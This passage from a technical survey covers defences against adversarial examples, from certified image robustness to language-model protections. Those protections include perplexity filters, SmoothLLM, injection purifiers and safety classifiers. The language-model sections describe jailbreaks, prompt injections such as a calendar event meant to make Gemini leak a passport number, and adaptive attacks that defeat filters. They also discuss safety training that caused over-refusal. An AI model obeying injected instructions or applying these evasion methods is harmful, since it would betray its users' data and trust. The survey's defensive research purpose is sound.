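The 12 claims could still be true, because extra computation at prediction time might make classifiers much more robust, although Tramèr argues that a shortage of training data limits them more. The theorem also doesn't cover patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a distance in the sense the proof needs. A buyer can still apply the check in a few minutes by subtracting the false-alarm rate, the missed-attack rate and the ordinary error rate from 100%, then comparing the result with the accuracy of the best robust classifier against perturbations half as large.

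### False alarms and rejected inputs

A detector's accuracy means little without its false-alarm rate, and Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught when 1% of ordinary inputs trigger an alarm. Even that rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a moderation service receives a million images a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector catches 80% of them. It flags 800 attacked images and 9,990 ordinary ones, so about 93% of the flagged images are false alarms. At 30 seconds each, checking the flagged images by hand would take about 90 hours of work a day. With the 28% false-alarm rate in the table above, the service would flag almost 280,000 ordinary images a day.

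A moderation service can at least hold a flagged image until a reviewer has looked at it. A small perturbation that fools the model is unlikely to fool the reviewer, who sees the original picture. However, Zhang and colleagues warned that attackers can test variants in private first and learn from the service's responses.

A moving car cannot wait when a detector rejects a frame. At 30 frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate produces an alarm every 3.3 seconds on average, and braking each time would be dangerous. The car could fall back on earlier frames or another sensor, but it must be able to drive safely without the rejected frame. A rejection may also be enough for an attacker who wants the car to miss a stop sign, since the car still hasn't read the sign. Published detector scores usually count a rejected attack as a success for the defence, but an evaluator should count it as a failure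 if the car has no good fallback.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing takes a vote among the model's predictions for many noisy copies of the input. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing the majority. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives the majority answer on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies. Then no change with an ℓ2 length below

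R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal number stays below with probability p. For pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. The formula also holds for more classes if the defender treats all the other answers as one rival class.

An attack of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The proof uses the worst case for the defender, in which the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to that movement. The majority's share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, an attack of length 1.0 lowers it from 99% to 63%, still a majority, and an attack of length 1.16 lowers it to 50%. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's design or on what the attacker knows, so an adaptive attack can't break the guarantee.

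However, the guarantee covers only small changes to the image. An ℓ2 length of 1.0 allows an attacker to change 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels each. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image by 4/255, the usual budget for adversarial training, has a length of 6.1. If the attacker changes every value equally, R = 1.16 covers less than one brightness level per value. The certificate also guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a certified prediction can still be wrong.

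More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet images. With σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 67% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%. With σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 57% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 37%.

These figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. In one of Li's tests on network traffic, accuracy under attack was up to 30 points higher than certified accuracy. Li attributes this gap to a cautious estimate from only 200 noisy copies. However, the test used transfer attacks, and a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy under attack.

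*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that a single successful attack inside the certified radius refutes a certificate, but not a claim of 70% robust accuracy, which already allows for failures.

### Why a certificate takes thousands of model calls

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates a lower bound on it from a sample of noisy copies. The table shows the best case, in which every copy gets the same answer. It uses σ = 0.5 and allows a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong.

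| Noisy copies | Largest p the defender can establish | Largest certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

Establishing p = 0.99 takes at least 688 copies, and more if any of them disagree. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000, which took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card.

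Predicting takes far less computation than certifying, because the defender only needs to know which answer is in the majority. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close to call. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. A defender can therefore certify a test set once, before deployment, and use fewer copies for live queries. An attacker can still force abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie, even inside the certified radius, so the defender again needs a plan for unanswered inputs.

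*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation by treating the network as linear near the input and calculating the effect of the noise. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nearly ten times faster certification. A deep network is only approximately linear, so a defender who needs a strict proof should check how the method accounts for the error.

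### Adding a denoiser

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so smoothing normally requires retraining. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead put a denoiser in front of the classifier. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier, so it also holds for the denoiser and classifier together. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the attack, which is a much easier problem because the defender knows what that noise looks like.

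On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 without a denoiser had 4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Adding a denoiser trained with access to the classifier raised this to 33%, and one trained on substitute classifiers raised it to 31%. By comparison, a network retrained on noisy images reached 52%. The denoiser trained on substitutes is useful to companies that rent a model, because they can add it without access to the weights. Salman and colleagues demonstrated this on image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. But each noisy copy requires a separate call to the service, so a vote among 100 copies multiplies the bill by 100.

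Better denoisers helped a great deal. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without training either. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, from 57% for the best earlier defence of any kind, and clean accuracy was 82.8%. At radius 3.0, which needs much more noise, certified accuracy was only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier defence.

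Carlini and colleagues used the diffusion model for a single denoising step. The usual many-step process makes sharper pictures, but it adds details that can change what the picture shows. The classifier was more accurate on the blurrier single-step images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also notes that errors accumulate over many steps. A newer sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps did better than the single step in Carlini and colleagues' tests, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

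DiffPure also adds noise and removes it, but it normally classifies an image after one random draw and has no proof of robustness. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on denoised images and reached 65.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy. The leaderboard's adversarially trained models for that radius average 76.4% under attack and 91.8% on clean images. The true difference in robustness is probably smaller than 11 points, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

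The defender can also use certificates to reject inputs. Suppose the system answers only when it can certify its prediction at radius 0.5, and an attacker moves a correctly classified and certified clean image by less than 1.0. If the system also certifies the attacked image, the point halfway between the two images lies inside both radii, so both must have the same label. The attacker can therefore cause a rejection but not a wrong answer. This follows a second construction by Tramèr, which turns a robust classifier into a detector. With Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system, the protection would apply to 71.1% of images, and the system would reject or misclassify the other 28.9% even without an attack.

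Every answer would then need a full certificate. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 images a second on an A100 GPU, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes. Certifying a million small images a day would take about 1,400 such GPUs, while a plain vote among 100 copies would need only two.

### Formal verification

Formal verification analyses the network's calculations instead of sampling its answers. In the simplest method, the verifier starts with the range each pixel can take within the budget and works out the range of every later value, layer by layer. In the earlier linear example, the dog photograph's score of 1.5 can move by at most 0.96, so it stays between 0.54 and 2.46, which proves the answer remains "dog".

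In a deep network, these ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two neurons copy the same input, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculated range is −2 to 2 because the method does not track that the two values are equal. Conservative methods like this one never certify a vulnerable prediction, but they fail to certify many robust ones.

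Exact methods avoid this by considering the on and off cases of each neuron separately. With 30 undecided neurons, there are more than a billion combinations. Solvers can rule out many of them at once, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs.

Defenders therefore train networks to be easy to verify, which limits what the networks can learn. A 2020 network that Tramèr cites had a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 39% when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255, and 33% at 8/255. Adversarially trained models on the leaderboard average 53.4% under attack at 8/255. But this kind of verification covers such a limit directly, unlike smoothing with Gaussian noise.

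Another approach builds the limit into the network. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, a change of length r can move a two-class score by at most r, so the certified radius is the size of the score. In an ordinary network, ten layers that could each double a distance would allow a 1,024-fold increase, making the certified radius tiny. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses weight matrices that rotate or reflect signals without stretching them, and scales this design to two billion weights. One run of the network gives both the prediction and the certificate, with no sampling error.

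The table compares results on ImageNet at radius 1.0.

| System | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noisy copies per certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | 57% | 37% | 100,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 77.1% | 54.3% | 10,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, built-in limit | 41.0% | 22.4% | None |

Carlini and colleagues' classifier was trained on more data than ImageNet, which explains part of its lead. Hu and colleagues improved on earlier networks of their kind by about 8 points, and accuracy was still rising as they made the network larger. But few companies would accept 41.0% clean accuracy in exchange for protection against rare attacks. The same design is better suited to smaller tasks and smaller perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with generated training images, it reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy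 at radius 0.14.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) write in *Contract And Conquer* that few deployed systems use certified defences because these slow down predictions, restrict the network's design and reduce accuracy. They say smoothing could make services such as medical diagnosis and content moderation slower or less accurate, and they expect developers to look for alternatives even as regulators begin to ask for evidence of robustness. Certification is easier to justify when each decision is important and can wait a few minutes, provided that a limit on the perturbation's ℓ2 length or on the change to each pixel value describes the attack the defender fears.

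## Preprocessing and training for language models

The two main text attacks on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other document, and the model follows them instead of the user's. Both resemble adversarial examples because the attacker changes the input without changing the right response, which is to refuse the jailbreak or carry out the user's own task. Papers usually report the attack success rate, so lower is better for a defence.

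### Text has no small changes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A token cannot be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Deleting a single word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) argue in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that limiting the size of an attacker's change to a prompt makes little sense. Nobody inspects a chat prompt by eye, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change small and can add as much text as the model accepts. They suggest limiting the attacker's computation instead.

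The defender can't make small changes to text either. A slight blur rarely alters what a photograph shows, but a language model must follow the exact wording, code, names and numbers in a prompt. Suppose a user writes, "Rename user_id to userId everywhere except in auth_test.py, and keep the timeout at 30 seconds." A paraphraser might turn this into, "Use camel case for the user ID across the project, apart from the tests, and keep the timeout short." The paraphrase is a fair summary, but the model will now skip every test file and may change the timeout.

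### The first comparison

Jain and colleagues tested filtering, preprocessing and a form of adversarial training against one automated attack, which adds a string of 20 random-looking tokens to a harmful request.

Their filter measures perplexity, or how surprising a language model finds a text of n tokens:

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" tested a perplexity filter, paraphrasing and retokenisation. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds the text, is above a threshold. Random-looking strings have high perplexity. For paraphrasing, ChatGPT rewrote each prompt, in the hope that this would remove the strange tokens. Retokenisation keeps the text but splits some tokens into smaller ones, so that "studying" becomes "study" and "ing".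 Like shifting an image by one pixel, this breaks the exact alignment the attack relies on.

| Defence | Model | Attack success, without and with the defence | Effect on ordinary requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 79% → 0% | 11% rejected |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 79% → 5% | Quality about 10% lower |
| Retokenisation | Vicuna | 79% → 52% | Win rate 54.4% → 47.6% |
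| Further training on harmful prompts written by people | Alpaca | 96% → 95% | Win rate 48.5% → 47.4% |

The win rate is the share of answers that a judge prefers to those of a reference model. Across five models, the filter rejected about 6% of ordinary prompts when it scored the whole prompt and 9% when it scored short stretches separately.

Paraphrasing cut the attack success rate on Vicuna to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no attack added. It did almost as well on Guanaco, where quality fell by about 15%. On Alpaca, 88% of attacks still succeeded, because preprocessing can at best restore the refusals a model already gives, and Alpaca answered 95% of harmful requests even without an attack.

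Retokenisation also raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suspect that models learn to refuse properly tokenised requests and refuse less reliably when the tokens are broken up.

The training result is weak evidence about adversarial training because none of the training prompts came from the attack, which could take hours to generate a single string. Jain and colleagues concluded that filters and preprocessing looked more promising for text than for images, mainly because the search methods of 2023 were weak, and warned that this might not last. They also showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphraser could get an attack through it.

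### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomised smoothing to jailbreaks:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a random q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge decide whether each answer is harmful.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers that agree with it.

If each altered copy has a probability α of producing a harmless answer, the probability that the vote stops the attack is

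Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the vote stops 99.4% of attacks. With α = 0.3, it stops only 15%, fewer than a single altered copy would. Voting therefore helps against brittle attacks and backfires against attacks that usually survive a few typing errors.

Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee by assuming that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Real attacks may not satisfy this assumption, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate instead.

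With more than six copies of the prompt, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of the random-looking attack from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. It only halved the success rate of a jailbreak written in ordinary language on Vicuna and GPT-4. An adaptive attack did no better than one that ignored the defence. Robey and colleagues present this as a strength, but Tramèr and colleagues list the same pattern as a sign of a weak evaluation. The adaptive attack also targeted an approximation of SmoothLLM rather than SmoothLLM itself.

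With q = 5 and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) notes that random character changes can stop a model from understanding ordinary requests, and uses changes that preserve meaning instead. But *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that most smoothing defences of this kind need a second model to paraphrase or judge. The second model adds computation and may itself need defending.

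### What text preprocessing does to ordinary requests

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, ran 11 defences on six small open models. The table shows results for four of the defences on Llama 3.1 8B. In self-paraphrase, the model rewrites the request before answering it.

| Defence | Instructions followed | School maths correct | Ordinary requests refused | Plain harmful requests answered |
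| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 81% | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 74% | 81% | 42.9% | 7.0% |
| Retokenisation | 39% | 63% | 24.3% | 16.5% |
| Self-paraphrase | 18% | 64% | 5.1% | 31.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 65% | 55% | 1.6% | 7.0% |

The instruction test checks details such as required formats, which a paraphrase easily loses. The drops in score are much larger than the 10–15% that Jain and colleagues found, probably because their test measured general quality and their paraphraser was a stronger model.

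The perplexity filter barely affected the first two tests but rejected more than 40% of ordinary requests on all six models. Zhang and colleagues still recommend such filters as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, which is hard to reconcile with that rejection rate. A better threshold might help, since the filters in the 2023 test rejected far fewer prompts.

The last column covers harmful questions with no jailbreak added, so it measures how the defences affect a model's existing refusals, not how well they stop attacks. It shows that self-paraphrase and retokenisation can weaken those refusals. SmoothLLM avoided this problem but increased delay and energy use by more than 400%.

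### Removing instructions from documents

Text purifiers try to delete injected instructions without changing the rest of a document. Few of them use diffusion models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists three diffusion-based defences for text classifiers and one for multimodal models.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, use a language model's own obedience to find the instructions:

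1. Give a small open model the document and tell it to follow any instructions inside.
2. Generate a single token and measure how much attention the model paid to each part of the document.
3. Delete runs of tokens that received a lot of attention.
4. Send the remaining text to the main model.

A more persuasive injection should attract more attention and so be easier to find. Cleaning several thousand tokens takes about 1.8 seconds. Geng and colleagues report attack success close to zero, including under their own adaptive attacks. They also report that both attacked and unattacked documents stay useful for the user's task after cleaning. However, they assume that a document normally contains no instructions of its own, and an agent that has to carry out a to-do list can't work from one with its instructions removed.

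Other purifiers differ in how they choose what to change. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) removes sentences that don't fit logically with the user's request, and reports attack success near zero. *VIGIL* (2026) rewrites commands in tool descriptions as neutral statements. *CommandSans* (2025) removes instructions token by token. It cut attack success on GPT-4o from 8.6% to 4.3% in one test and from 3.5% to 1.1% in another.

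*PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tested defences on excerpts from real company filings, regulations, research abstracts and incident reports. Language models wrote the tasks, as well as injections that imitated each document's professional style. Pai's own purifier scores each sentence for signs of injection, lists the document's facts, rewrites the suspicious parts and checks that the facts remain.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 122 | Legitimate tasks completed |
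| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31 | 91.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 30 | 82.8% |
| Spotlighting | 23 | 92.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (a safety classifier) | 23 | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 19 | 86.9% |

In Pai's earlier tests on artificial documents, paraphrasing cut attack success by 55–84%. In these tests, it stopped one more attack than no defence and lowered task completion by 9 points. PARSE stopped the most attacks, but only four more than spotlighting, which is too small a difference to rank the two. Spotlighting marks the retrieved text as untrusted and needs no extra model call, while a document that goes through all of PARSE needs at least five. Pai did not test any of these defences against an adaptive attacker.

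Sanitisers that apply fixed rules need much less computation than those that use a language model. The one in *SPILLWAY* (2026) needs no model call. The one in *Antares-Smaug* (2026) removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and drops sentences that match a list of suspicious phrases. It left clean accuracy unchanged on 566 items, but according to the paper's title, such sanitisers miss unseen variants. The language-model sanitiser in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) more than doubled an agent's output tokens.

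### Results under adaptive attack

Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences for language models. Google DeepMind's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured how much difference adapting the attack makes. In the test, an attacker used a shared calendar event to try to make Gemini 2.0 send them the user's passport number. The table gives the success rate of the best of three automated attacks.

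| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | – |
| Paraphrasing | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Classifier that sees only the user's request and the model's response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

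In two rows, the informed attacker did worse than the uninformed one. The report suggests that these defences give the attack's search poor feedback, as obfuscated gradients do in attacks on image models. A real attacker can use either kind of attack, so the higher figure in each row is the one to plan for.

The last two defences may look better here than they would elsewhere. This attack aimed to extract private information, which the warning tells the model not to reveal. The warning could also block sharing that the user had asked for. The last classifier never reads the attacker's text directly and only checks whether the model's action fits the user's request. It can catch an agent that sends a passport number when asked for a summary, but it may miss an attack that changes the address when the user has asked the agent to forward emails.

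Results also carried over poorly between model versions. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, paraphrasing had cut the success rate of two of the three attacks to below 1% in an email test, without reducing the quality of summaries. Paraphrasing also adds delay, because it must finish before the main model can start. A classifier can read the input while the model runs, and the system can discard the answer if the classifier flags the request.

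### Why training needs continuous changes

Adversarial training for images needs about ten attack steps per example, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change every pixel slightly. For text, the gradient is only a rough guide to which tokens to try, so the attack has to test candidates one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. According to Robey and colleagues, the usual search takes about 256,000 model queries for a single string. Measured in forward passes, that is equivalent to about 85,000 ordinary training steps on the same example.

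Defenders avoid this search by changing the numbers inside the model. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the defender can add a small change δ to these numbers and run a gradient attack as if they were pixels. Training then minimises the sum of two averages:

(harmful prompts) max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, e(x) + δ, safe answer)

(ordinary prompts) L(θ, e(x), helpful answer)

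where e(x) is the embedded prompt. The first term is the min-max objective used for images. The second keeps the model useful. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses ε = 0.05, with one dataset of harmful requests and another of ordinary conversations.

Most of the changed embeddings match no real text, but according to the Gemini report, Xhonneux and colleagues had earlier found that the resulting robustness can still transfer to attacks made of real tokens. The training doesn't guarantee robustness to these attacks, because a long jailbreak in ordinary language may be far from the original prompt's embedding.

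Latent adversarial training applies adversarial changes to activations deeper in the network. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) computes these changes from harmful prompts alone, without targeting a fixed harmful answer, which saves memory. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a lighter alternative to updating all the model's weights. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the hardest examples and reports substantially lower attack success than earlier embedding methods, with similar computing time and loss of usefulness.

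Over-refusal is the main risk. Jain and colleagues found that a model trained only to refuse harmful prompts soon refused harmless ones too. When they also trained it away from harmful answers, it replied to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". Even with fewer harmful prompts, it ended up repeating a single token. A test of general ability can miss milder cases if it contains few sensitive-sounding requests. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* therefore also measures refusals of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and buyers should ask for the results of both tests.

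### Adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on real text instead of altered embeddings. It used automated attacks to produce thousands of successful prompt injections, paired them with responses that ignored the injection and completed the user's task, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. It also used adversarial reinforcement learning. Most of the compute-intensive search for attacks took place before fine-tuning rather than at every training step.

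The average success rate of three adaptive attacks across two scenarios fell from 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5. The strongest attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario, whose tool was not in the training data. Adding the warning reduced this to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning.

Injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Testing Gemini 2.5 with these older attacks alone would have given a much better impression of its robustness.

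The report says that the training did not harm general ability, and cites a public leaderboard score similar to those of other top models of the time. This score shows that the model was competitive, but not how it would have scored without adversarial training. The two Gemini versions also differ in many other ways, so the fall from 89% to 42% does not isolate the training's effect.

### Classifiers in front of the model

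Large developers also screen traffic with classifiers, which do not alter the user's words. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for inputs and one for outputs, both trained on synthetic examples of allowed and forbidden topics. Leaving out the synthetic harmless examples made the classifiers considerably less robust, probably because those examples help define the boundary between allowed and forbidden content.

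*Exstill* (2026) collects the developers' own figures. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, Anthropic's first system cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean up to 3,800 extra refusals per million harmless requests.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the newer system, which works in two stages. A small probe reads the model's internal activations during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Because the probe reuses the model's existing calculations, the whole system adds only about 1% to computation. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that it refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, no single attack produced answers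 to all eight test questions as detailed as an undefended model's. An attack that worked on only some of the questions would not have met this standard.

An attack that the probe misses never reaches the strong classifier. OpenAI accepts a similar risk by using small classifiers to select what its slower safety model assesses. It sometimes runs that model in the background to avoid delays. It also monitors all tool use by its Astra models outside the company, which it says takes significant computation.

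A company that rents a model can't build such a probe because it can't read the model's activations, but it can put a separate classifier in front. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared several. One with 86 million weights cut attack success by 54.0% and usefulness by 0.8%, while one with 7 billion weights cut them by 79.9% and 9.6%. Combining these two with a third, larger classifier cut attack success by 94.2% and usefulness by 9.9%. The three separate usefulness losses add up to much more, 17.1%, probably because the classifiers reject many of the same harmless requests. A perplexity filter cut attack success by only 19.2% and usefulness by 8.9%, so the small classifier is a much better starting point for a company with limited computing power.
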